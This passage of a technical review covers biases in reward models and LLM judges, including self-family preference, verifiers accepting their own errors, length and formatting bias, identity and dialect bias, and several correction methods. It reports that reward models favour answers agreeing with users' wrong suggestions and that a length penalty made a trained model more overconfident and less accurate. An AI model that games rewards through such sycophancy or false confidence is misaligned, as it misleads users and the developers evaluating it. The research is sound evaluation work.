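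CHARM assumes that people would choose Gemma's answer 42% of the time on the prompts used for the correction. Those prompts came from eight preference datasets, while the Elo ratings reflect the questions that visitors to Chatbot Arena asked. If Gemma is good at creative writing and bad at factual questions, its true win rate depends on the mix of prompts, and an offset fitted to the overall rating would be wrong for both kinds of prompt.

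Zhu and colleagues sorted their prompts into six categories and found mismatch degrees from 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions. If they used the same overall Elo ratings for every category, as seems likely, the reward model's scores implied that Gemma would win about 94% of the factual comparisons, which is hard to explain by skill alone. Some of the variation between categories may reflect real differences in the two models' relative skill, which a single overall rating doesn't capture. Still, fitting a separate offset for each category raised RM-Bench accuracy from 71.4% to 72.3%, so the variation is at least partly due to errors in the reward model's scores.

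The researchers also repeated the correction with newer Elo ratings and got almost the same accuracy. Both ratings had risen by 40 to 60 points, but the expected win rate depends only on the difference between them, so it moved only from 42% to about 45%. The result shows that a small error in the target win rate does little harm to accuracy. It gives little evidence of how well the correction would work on a set of prompts where Gemma would really win 20% or 60% of the time.

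Training directly on human votes did not work as a substitute. After training on a public set of 55,000 Arena comparisons, Skywork's mismatch degree was still 0.46 and its RM-Bench accuracy had dropped to 60.4%. Zhu and colleagues note that such datasets contain few comparisons involving the overrated model, whereas an Elo rating combines evidence from many opponents. A developer with an unusual mix of prompts could instead collect human comparisons between the two models on those prompts and use the observed win rate as the target. With 400 comparisons, the 95% interval would be about plus or minus 5 percentage points. Either way, the corrected reward model will also reflect the voters' tastes, including any tendency to choose confident answers that are wrong.

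LLM judges can also overrate Gemma. Based on Elo ratings, DeepSeek-V3 should have beaten Gemma on about 71% of 1,000 prompts, but Skywork-Critic, a judge trained for comparisons, chose DeepSeek-V3 only 34% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 chose it 79% of the time and Qwen3-8B 77%, so DeepSeek-R1's result isn't clear evidence of bias toward a model from the same developer. To separate such bias from general differences between judges, researchers need several judges and several candidate sources.

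### Separating strictness, quality and family

The average score that judge j gives to source c can be written as

score(j, c) = overall average + leniency of j + quality of c + match between j and c.

With a single judge, researchers can't separate the last two terms. A Qwen judge may score Qwen answers highly because they are good or because Qwen wrote them. In a crossed design, every judge rates answers from every source, so researchers can compare different judges' scores for the same answers.

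*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used such a design with four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each of four judges, one from each family, compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders. This gave 9,312 judgments, and no judge rated its own output. Each comparison awards one point, split equally in a tie, so all judges give the same total and none can be more lenient overall than another. The table shows the average points per comparison.

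| Family | From its own judge to this family | From its own judge to the other families | From the other judges to this family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 |

The differences between the first two columns of numbers mostly measure the quality of each family's answers, since they have a correlation of 0.95 with the families' overall strength. They show the Qwen judge favouring its own family by 0.160 and the Yi judge not favouring its own at all, but the other judges also gave high scores to Qwen's answers and low ones to Yi's.

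The first and third columns cover the same answers and differ only in the judge. The gap between them is 0.076 for both Qwen and Yi, 0.084 for Gemma and 0.034 for Llama. The average is 0.067, with an interval from 0.053 to 0.084.

This design defines quality as whatever the judges agree on. A crossed panel can therefore show whether a judge favours its own model family, but detecting a model that every judge overrates requires an outside standard, such as human votes.

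Awuni and colleagues also checked whether unmeasured differences in quality could explain the result. They added the human verdict to the regression for 248 comparisons on which two annotators agreed, and the family coefficient barely changed (0.370 without the verdict and 0.382 with it). This check is useful because the human verdicts are independent of the judges, although the annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items they labelled.

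A judge may favour answers from its own family because their text is more familiar, which the researchers measured by the probability that the judge's language model gives to each token. Tokens in same-family answers were about twice as probable, on a geometric average, as those in other answers. When the researchers added this measure to the regression, the family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116, so the estimated increase in an answer's odds of winning from sharing a family with the judge fell from about 35% to 12%.

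Familiarity therefore accounts for much of the statistical association, but the regression doesn't establish that it causes the preference. Some third property, such as a clear structure, might make an answer both more predictable to the judge and more highly rated. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can also change the other coefficients even if that variable explains none of the original effect. To test causation, an experiment would need to vary how predictable answers are without changing their quality.

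Swapping the order of the answers also changed the judges' choice of winner in 55% of comparisons, and in 79% for the Gemma judge. Awuni and colleagues counted these cases as ties, which removes the effect of order but also dilutes any family preference. Among comparisons with a stable winner, the average gap was 0.211 instead of 0.067. However, these comparisons aren't a random sample, and some judges contributed many more of them than others.

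### Why the studies disagree

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found no clear preference among models for their own writing. It used data from an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five language models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same product, research paper or film. The same five models had written the model-written descriptions, so this was also a crossed design. Żatuchin estimated how much more often a model chose its own text than expected from that text's general appeal and the model's overall tendency to choose model-written text. Over 21,828 choices, the difference was 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

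All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. This shared preference was much stronger than favouritism between models, and is a larger concern for someone filtering a mix of human and model-written answers. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest. The analysis uses public data.

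The result is less at odds with the judge panel than it first appears. In Laurito's data, every model-written text competed with a human one. In the panel, the families competed with one another, so a bonus for one family took points from the rest. If each judge adds d to its own family's points, it takes d/3 from each of the other three. The gap between a family's own judge and the others is then

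d + d/3 = (4/3) · d.

A gap of 0.067 corresponds to a bonus of about 5 percentage points, with an interval from 4.0 to 6.3. Żatuchin's interval reaches 4.6, so both studies are compatible with an effect of a little over 4 points. They may also have measured different effects, since one tested a model's preference for its own text and the other for text by related models. The only related models in Laurito's data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, showed no sign of favouring each other, but one pair is not enough to draw a conclusion.

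Whether the own-model premium is statistically significant also depends on the method. It looked highly significant (z = 3.9) when Żatuchin treated the 21,828 choices as separate evidence, but the results for individual pairs of models varied about four times as much as chance variation in the choices would predict. In a better test, which shuffles the labels saying which model is which, a premium this large appeared 14% of the time. More prompts can't fix this. If the true premium were 5 points, a study with five models and 200 choices per pair would detect it 66% of the time. Increasing the choices to 3,000 per pair would raise that only to 85%, about the same as using eight models with 200 choices per pair.

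The effects are much stronger when verifiers check answers known to be wrong. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that answer questions about medical images. Every model judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. The regression controlled for how readily each verifier accepts answers and how easily each generator's errors are accepted. All six verifiers still accepted their own errors more often than these two factors predicted, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At the lowest ratio, a verifier that would otherwise accept half of a set of wrong answers would accept 70% of them if they were its own, and at the highest it would accept 90%.

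A model probably overrates its own wrong answers mainly because it repeats its errors, rather than because it prefers its own prose. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. A model that misreads a scan when answering is likely to misread it again when checking, so a second model with different weaknesses would be a better verifier. Repeated errors can be a severe problem even for a judge with no preference for its own prose.

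Other differences between studies come from how they control for quality. In one study in Żatuchin's review, which used tasks with checkable answers, strong judges favoured their own answers mostly because those answers were right. In another, which used pairs of equal quality, eight of 20 judges favoured their own text and nine favoured the other text. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that every evaluator favours text from related models, or apply a standard correction for that bias.

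### What a reward model inherits

Reward models can also favour answers from their own model family. Malik and colleagues used reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen to score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. They ranked the answers within each prompt and compared how each group of reward models ranked the same source. Each group ranked answers from its own base model, or from that model's family, slightly higher than the other groups did. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data also ranked Tulu's answers higher, but the preference for the base model's family remained when the researchers compared reward models with the same training data.

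One reason may be that developers usually build a reward model by adding a score output to a language model and then training it on preferences, which can leave some of the original model's biases in place. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten reward models based on Llama or Gemma with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as a possible answer. The Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", while the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever.

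The original language models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to these words. To compare them more closely, the researchers treated the difference between two language models as a reward:

r(x, y) = c(x) + β · ln(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)).

This is the reward that would turn model π₁ into model π₂ through KL-regularised training, and again leaves the prompt offset c(x) undetermined. The researchers gave more weight to tokens that at least one model was likely to produce, because the ratio can be extreme for tokens that neither is likely to produce. In all 21 comparisons of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, the reward that would turn the Gemma model into the Llama model was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

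Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings. On a dataset of 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. On another dataset, about 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap. But a reward model based on Qwen still differed from both after training on a similar number of pairs, so no single amount of data is sure to be enough.

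These experiments mostly used single words, so they don't show how much the inherited values affect the scores of full answers. They establish that traces of the base model can remain after preference training, which makes Malik's result easier to explain. They also suggest that two reward models with the same benchmark accuracy could select noticeably different answers from the same pool, particularly when prompts ask for opinions or advice.

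Choosing a reward model from an unrelated family might avoid bias when filtering candidates, but it can reduce the gains from reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a Tulu model that began with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Reasonably accurate reward models from the Tulu family, trained on similar prompts, raised the average to about 60. Three reward models based on Llama Instruct scored higher on RewardBench 2 than any of these but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

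### Errors that are harder to detect

Some models' errors may be harder to detect, even for a verifier that favors no model. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and verify one another's solutions. The models had 2 to 72 billion parameters, except GPT-4o, whose size is not public. The problems included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 in academic subjects and 901 in verbal and scientific reasoning. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning, then gave a verdict of correct or incorrect. For each problem, it judged four correct and four incorrect solutions from each model where possible.

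Most verifiers accepted more than 70% of correct solutions. As generators got stronger, this share rose somewhat, while the share of incorrect solutions that verifiers rejected fell by much more. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every generator had made at least one error, so the drop doesn't simply reflect strong models failing on harder problems. Family preference might contribute to the Qwen2.5-72B result, since the verifier and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend.

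Zhou, Xu and colleagues attribute the trend to the kinds of errors models make. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently to a wrong answer. The researchers had another language model check the solutions for surface-level errors and found that these became less frequent as generators got stronger.

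An acceptance is therefore stronger evidence of correctness for some sources than for others. Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. If p is the share of a source's answers that are correct, then

odds that an accepted answer is correct = [p / (1 − p)] · [share of correct answers accepted / share of incorrect answers accepted].

Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepts 90% of correct solutions from both generators. An acceptance then multiplies the odds that a Llama-3.1-8B solution is correct by 0.90/0.32, or about 2.8. The factor for a Qwen3-32B solution is 0.90/0.83, or about 1.1.

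| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect solutions accepted | 32% | 83% |
| Accepted solutions correct, if 50% of all solutions are | 74% | 52% |
| Accepted solutions correct, if 80% of all solutions are | 92% | 81% |

A strong model usually gets more answers right before filtering, so its accepted answers may still be better. But if 50% of Llama's answers and 70% of Qwen's are correct before filtering, 74% of Llama's accepted answers would be correct and only 72% of Qwen's, making the weaker model's accepted answers slightly more reliable. The exact share of correct solutions accepted matters little here, since raising it to 98% for Qwen would change its 72% only to 73%.

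In the study, filtering closed much of the accuracy gap between two generators. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the difference was 2.5 points. Filtering helped the strongest generators less, because too many of their errors passed the filter. Replacing a weak verifier with GPT-4o didn't help much for these generators.

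These verdicts could mean either that the verifier is worse at telling a strong model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, or that it gives higher ratings to everything the strong model writes. Suppose a verifier's internal scores are normally distributed, and it accepts 90% of Llama's correct solutions and 32% of its incorrect ones. An upward shift in scores that raised acceptance of incorrect solutions to 83% would raise acceptance of correct ones to 99.7%. Because acceptance of correct solutions can't exceed 100%, such a shift would look much like a loss of the ability to detect errors.

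A stricter threshold for the strong model's candidates can correct an upward shift in their scores, but it can't restore lost information. With numerical scores, a developer can check for a shift by setting a separate threshold for each source. Iyengar did this, and the results suggested mostly a shift, but verifiers that write out their reasoning may behave differently.

### When the score depends on who finishes the solution

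The problem is more fundamental for process reward models, which score a solution step by step. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) interprets the score as the probability that a language model continuing from this step will reach the correct answer. That probability depends on which language model continues. After the same good first step, a strong model might finish correctly 90% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. The process reward model receives only the problem and the steps so far, so if it gives this step a single score, that score can't be right for both language models.

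Park and colleagues measured the true probabilities by having each model continue from the same point many times and counting the correct answers. They compared these probabilities with scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading open process reward model. The table shows calibration error and accuracy for six generators on MATH500 and on AIME, a much harder competition.

| Generator | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 error | AIME accuracy | AIME error |
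|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24 | 3% | 0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.16 | 9% | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 9% | 0.35 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.13 | 8% | 0.48 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 | 14% | 0.51 |

Most of the error came from scores that were too high. Park and colleagues conclude that the overestimation is worse for weaker models and harder problems. The MATH500 results support this, but on AIME the weakest model had the smallest error and the most accurate had the largest, so a developer can't predict the size of the error from a model's general ability alone. A likely reason for the AIME result is that the R1 models, which learned from a strong reasoning model, write convincing steps even on problems they will get wrong. This would fit the finding that strong generators' errors are harder to detect.

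To recalibrate the scores for a particular generator, the researchers collected solutions to 500 training problems and estimated the probability of success from each intermediate step. They then replaced the reward model's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of this probability, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. If p is the measured probability and r is the prediction for quantile q, the loss is

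q · max(0, p − r) + (1 − q) · max(0, r − p).

For the 10th percentile, q is 0.1, so the loss penalizes predicting too high nine times as much as predicting too low by the same amount. Training therefore pushes the prediction down to a level that the true probability should exceed about 90% of the time. This gives the developer a cautious estimate in addition to the median, which is a typical one.

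With the median as the score, the calibration error fell for every generator, to between 0.09 and 0.15 on MATH500 and to less than 0.10 on AIME. The lowest error was 0.004, for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME. But that model almost never solves an AIME problem, so a score near zero for every step would be almost perfectly calibrated without identifying any good solutions.

The recalibrated scores were useful for deciding how many solutions to sample. If each solution has probability p of being correct, the number needed for a probability C of getting at least one correct solution is

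n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

For C = 0.99, this means 7 attempts if p is 0.5 and 44 if p is 0.1, so an inflated estimate of p leads to too few attempts. With a limit of 64 attempts per problem, the original scores led to an average of about one on MATH500. Llama-3.2-1B got 23% of the problems right this way, compared with 48% when it always used all 64. With the cautious recalibrated estimates, it got 46% right using 64% of the maximum number of attempts.

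Simpler corrections, including temperature scaling, apply the same adjustment to every step with a given score. The new output layer can also use the content of the problem and the steps so far, so it can adjust two equal scores differently. The simpler corrections worked fairly well for Llama-3.2-1B, whose scores were almost always too high, but often failed when Park and colleagues moved from MATH500 to AIME. The AIME results suggest that an adjustment that suits a generator on familiar problems may be far off on harder ones, which is a reason to check calibration for each combination of generator and domain, as multicalibration does.

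## Separating style from quality and from source

A source can score too high because of how it writes, as the overrated Gemma model seems to have done with its emojis and bold text. Suppose a reward model scores each answer on quality and adds 0.5 for every 100 words. If model A writes about 400 words per answer and model B about 200, A's answers score about 1.0 higher than equally good answers from B. Subtracting 1.0 from A's scores corrects this as long as A keeps writing 400 words. If A is later asked for brief answers and writes 200 words, it will score 1.0 lower than B for the same quality. A regression with terms for quality, source and length can separate the effects of source and length, but only if lengths vary within each source. If A always wrote 400 words and B always 200, a bonus for length and a bonus for A would produce the same scores.

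Prompting the same model to write in different styles helps separate the effect of style from that of source. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took answers from five language models, each prompted to write normally, concisely and verbosely, and calculated how much each model's win rate varied. This measure, called gameability, was between 15% and 38% for ten leading reward models of 2024, where 0% would mean no variation. A preference for particular models can't explain the result because the source stays the same, but some answers may get better or worse in quality when a model has to be brief.

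### When a style preference is an error

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One has bold text and several paragraphs but includes an invented "autumn hormone", while the other is short, plain and correct. The reward model FsfairX scored the wrong answer −3.031 and the correct one −3.047. The gap is tiny, but a reward model that accounted for factual accuracy should have scored the correct answer clearly higher.

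However, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* notes that people usually prefer more detailed and comprehensive responses, which take more words. Lists and headings can also make instructions easier to follow. A reward model that gave long and short answers the same average score might therefore fail to reward some of what its users want.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, offer a definition that allows for both cases. A feature such as length is spurious if it gives no information about quality beyond what the prompt and the response's other features already give:

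E[quality | prompt, other features, length] = E[quality | prompt, other features].

Whether length counts as relevant depends on which other features the developer measures. If they include the number of correct and relevant facts, length may add nothing; otherwise, it is partly a proxy for that number and counts as relevant. Its relevance also depends on the dataset, because extra words may be useful detail in one and padding in another.

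*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower standard, under which wordiness alone should not make a reward model prefer an incorrect answer to a correct one. Scores may still be related to length overall.

### Length, hedging and agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues tested an older reward model based on DeBERTa and four newer ones near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each problem in a set of school mathematics problems, they generated a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length, and a wordy version of the correct one, almost three times as long. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column shows the effect of a correction described below.

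| Reward model | Normal length | Wordy | Wordy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

DeBERTa couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually chose the wordier ones. The newer models had the opposite bias, possibly because their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses. A developer who assumed that all reward models favour length and added a length penalty would probably make these four worse at judging mathematics.

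Hedging also lowered scores. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. A language model that expresses doubt could therefore score lower than an equally accurate one that doesn't. The reward models also tended to favor answers that agreed with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred it 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right.

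The correction works on the reward model's internal activations, a list of numbers h from which it computes the score. For length, the researchers averaged h over wordy solutions, subtracted the average over concise ones, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction p that represents wordiness. They then removed the part of h that lies along it before the model computed the score:

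h′ = h − (p · h) p.

The method brought accuracy on wordy solutions closer to accuracy on normal ones for all five models, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. It also greatly reduced the penalty for hedging, but it did not work well for agreement with the user. On one set of tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B went from following wrong suggestions 37% of the time to 16%, but it also went from following helpful ones 57% of the time to 17%.

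Such corrections can also change the scale of scores. For one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction lowered the average score of the better responses in RewardBench 2 from 18.1 to 3.3, although accuracy changed by less than a point for every Skywork model. The developer would then need to reset any global threshold.

### Text that resembles a particular model's

To study style more broadly, Fein and colleagues measured how typical a response is of a given language model. They calculated the response's negative log-likelihood (NLL) per byte under that model and compared it with the median for nine other models:

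typicality = median NLL per byte for the other models − NLL per byte for this model.

A positive value means that this model assigns the text a higher probability than the others do. This comparison removes the effect of text that is easy for every model to predict. The researchers calculated typicality for ten Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 4,800 responses, then correlated it with each reward model's scores.

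The average size of the correlations was about 0.1. Squaring a rank correlation gives roughly the share of variation in ranks it accounts for, which here is about 1%. Fein and colleagues report correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, or 4% to 16% of the variation. The largest was 0.37, or about 14%, between scores from the smallest Skywork model and typicality for Qwen2.5-7B.

All five reward models, including those based on Llama and DeBERTa, gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. Scores from the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of 0.06 with typicality for Qwen3-8B, but 0.17 with typicality for Llama-3.1-8B. A preference for the reward model's own family therefore doesn't explain this pattern well. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to reward styles that are common in their preference data.

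Fein and colleagues describe the correlations as contamination, but their test doesn't control for quality. If Qwen2.5-7B assigns higher probabilities to good answers than other models do, even a perfect reward model would show a positive correlation. The researchers also pooled 2,400 prompts, so the correlations may partly reflect differences between prompts. The figures of 1% and 4% to 16% are therefore better read as the size of an association than of an error. The researchers doubt that a simple correction could remove it, because style is mixed up with content.

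### Statements of identity

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* by adding short prefixes such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." to responses. They first gave the reward model two copies of the same response with different prefixes. An unbiased model should choose each prefix half the time. They then added prefixes to better and worse responses and measured the change in accuracy.

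One reward model, based on Llama 2 and trained on legal advice from Reddit, scored responses higher with the prefix "I am a woman." than without it 98.8% of the time. A tiny but consistent bonus could produce the same figure, so the change in accuracy is a better measure of the effect's size. Accuracy was 79% without prefixes and fell by 18 percentage points when only the worse response began with "I am a woman." The bonus was therefore large enough to outweigh many real differences between responses.

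The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit data scored responses higher when they began with "I am a woman." than with "I am a man.", and generally higher with "I am black." than with "I am white." Responses with no prefix scored lowest. Models trained on Anthropic's dataset of chatbot responses scored responses with no prefix above those with either gender prefix, and tended to score "white" above "black". Part of the difference makes sense, since a person giving advice may mention who they are, while it is strange for a chatbot to claim to be a woman.

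The base models had different preferences before reward training, but all had similar ones after training on the Reddit data. This is good evidence that the shared preferences came mainly from the data, unlike the value differences that Christian and colleagues traced to base models.

To reduce the bias, Kumar and colleagues added three copies of every training pair, with random prefixes and the original preference label. Prefixes then affected accuracy much less, and accuracy without prefixes stayed about the same. Training with racial prefixes also reduced the bias from gender prefixes, and vice versa. The method assumes that the author's identity doesn't affect quality, which is reasonable for most legal advice but less so if someone asks for first-hand experience.

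### Dialect

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, using rules to convert 1,843 RewardBench items from mainstream English. Pairwise accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was significant for 12 models. All 17 models also scored the mainstream responses higher, with effect sizes of 0.44 to 1.03 (0.5 is usually considered medium and 0.8 large).

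On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six reward models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the African American Language versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. The reward models may have scored the converted RewardBench items lower partly because the conversions sounded unnatural. In an earlier evaluation, speakers of the dialect rated text converted with some of the same rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

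Most of the human-written pairs began as tweets in African American Language that people translated into mainstream English. A bias against translated text could therefore lower the dialect's scores in the first test and raise them in the second. The second test also used an empty prompt, which is unusual input for a reward model. A developer with users who write in this dialect would need natural responses to real prompts, rated by speakers of the dialect, to find out whether a global threshold treats those users equally.

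Mire and colleagues also found that reward models favour replies in mainstream English even when the prompt is in African American Language. The researchers don't assume that a chatbot should reply in the user's dialect, and recommend working with speakers of the dialect to find out what they want.

### Subtracting the average score at each length

Huang and colleagues correct scores without retraining the reward model or collecting quality labels. They assume that

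score = true reward + b(length),

where b is a bonus that depends only on length and changes gradually. The correction has three steps:

1. Record the length of every scored response in characters.
2. For each response, average the scores of responses with a similar length.
3. Subtract this local average from the response's score.

Suppose responses of about 500 characters have an average score of 1.0 and those of about 1,500 characters have an average of 2.0. Subtracting the average for each length changes a short response's score from 1.6 to 0.6 and a long response's score from 2.2 to 0.2, so the short response now ranks higher.

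A plain average depends heavily on which lengths the developer counts as similar, so the researchers prefer to fit a line to the scores of responses with nearby lengths, giving more weight to the closest lengths and less to outliers. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

This version raised RewardBench scores by an average of 2.93 points across 33 reward models. The paper's headline gain of 3.11 points comes from subtracting 0.001 per character from each reward before applying the method. That penalty alone raised scores by 2.18 points. Applying the method to the number of headings, lists and bold phrases instead of length raised scores by 1.86 points. Correcting for both formatting and length raised them by 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone.

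The method assumes that average quality doesn't vary with length. If the 1,500-character responses were in fact one point better, the method would remove that difference. A gap between the mean scores of two languages is ambiguous in the same way. Huang and colleagues state the assumption and consider it valid for a general set of prompts, but it fails on RewardBench, where the shorter response is correct 60% of the time. Many of the reward models favoured longer responses, so almost any moderate correction towards shorter ones would help there. The largest average gain, 3.14 points, came from subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bonus. On a benchmark where the longer response was usually better, the same correction might lower accuracy.

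Pooling scores across prompts can also make length seem to raise scores when it doesn't. Suppose length has no effect among responses to the same prompt, but responses to prompts that need long answers tend to score higher. Longer responses will then score higher on average in the pooled data, and subtracting this apparent length bonus will unfairly penalise the longer of two responses to the same prompt.

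Fein and colleagues found signs of this when they applied the correction to 64 responses for each AlpacaEval prompt. The average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 over the whole pool, but rose from 0.10 to 0.12 within prompts. On mathematics problems, the correction lowered best-of-64 accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%, while removing the length direction from the activations raised it to 62.8%. In a filter that covers several subjects, the pooled correction could also remove too many answers from subjects that need long ones.

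### Changing the neurons linked to style

Shinoda and colleagues' method, CIRM, also changes the reward model's activations. It targets five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. The researchers used 500 RewardBench examples to find the neurons whose activations correlated most strongly with each feature. When the reward model scores a new response, CIRM sets these neurons to their median values from those examples. This is meant to estimate the score the response would get if all responses had the same style. CIRM changed 1.7% of the neurons in the reward model GRM and less than 0.1% in FsfairX.

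In RM-Bench's Easy pairs, the better response has the more elaborate style, and in its Hard pairs, the worse response does. A reward model whose scores didn't depend on style should be about equally accurate on both.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, none | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX, local regression | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
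| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| GRM, none | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM, local regression | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.2 | 47.6 | 68.6 |

Huang's local regression reversed FsfairX's style preference but almost eliminated GRM's, so the same method can overcorrect one reward model and suit another. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that CIRM avoids the losses on Easy pairs, but this is mostly because it changes very little. The gap between Easy and Hard went from 39 to 40 points for FsfairX and from 41 to 39 for GRM.

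CIRM helped more when the researchers used the reward models to label training data for Llama 3. With GRM, the trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 41.9%. With FsfairX, it rose from 37.8% to 39.5%, but the share of labels that favoured the longer response stayed at about 63%, so this gain may have a cause other than reduced length bias, or it may be noise. Setting neurons to the same values for every response could also make scores more comparable across prompts, but these tests only compare responses to the same prompt.

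### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues studied what happens when a developer corrects a reward for length and then trains a language model on it. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using the reward

r′ = r − λ · (number of tokens) / 100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They repeated each setting with four random seeds. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

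The researchers call this reward bias substitution. When length no longer raises the reward, training favours other features that the reward model scores highly. Confidence is a plausible substitute because hedging takes extra words, and Fein and colleagues found that the same reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, strongly penalised hedging. Accuracy may also have fallen more directly, because shorter answers leave less room for reasoning. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

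A fixed audit set can't reliably detect this problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four cases that share a reward model, correction and audit set but have different starting models. The audit results are identical in all four, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response. But after training, the correction succeeds cleanly in the first case, improves quality but strengthens another bias in the second, does harm through another bias in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth. The outcomes differ because the trained models write different responses from those in the audit set.

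The researchers therefore recommend testing a correction with best-of-n or a short training run, using at least two different starting models. The developer should measure correctness along with length, confidence and agreement with the user. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to show that its correction had removed one bias without strengthening another.

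Filtering a fixed pool carries less of this risk, because the developer can draw the audit set from the pool itself. But a strict filter still selects for whatever the reward model scores highly after the correction. A developer who corrects for length can check this by comparing the answers accepted before and after the correction, including how often they hedge and which models wrote them.

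## Correcting scores that are not comparable

A developer who finds a mismatch between groups can correct the scores in several ways. These methods need different data and rely on different assumptions about quality. If a method's assumptions are false, the correction can do more harm than the mismatch did.

| Correction | What it needs | What it removes | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset from matched content | Equally good answers in every group | A shift | Scores at quality levels missing from the matched set |
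| Standardising by group | Scores only | Differences in mean and spread | Real differences in average quality and its range |
| Quantile mapping | Scores only | Any distortion that keeps the order within a group | All real differences in quality between groups |
| Calibration curve per group | Correctness labels in every group | Differences in what a score implies about correctness | Small groups, where the curve follows noise |
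| Multicalibration | Labels and group memberships, or features that reflect them | The same differences, in overlapping groups | Small combinations of group and score |
| Retraining | New ratings or preference pairs | Errors that the new data penalises | Existing thresholds, and traits nobody measured |

### Offsets and standardising
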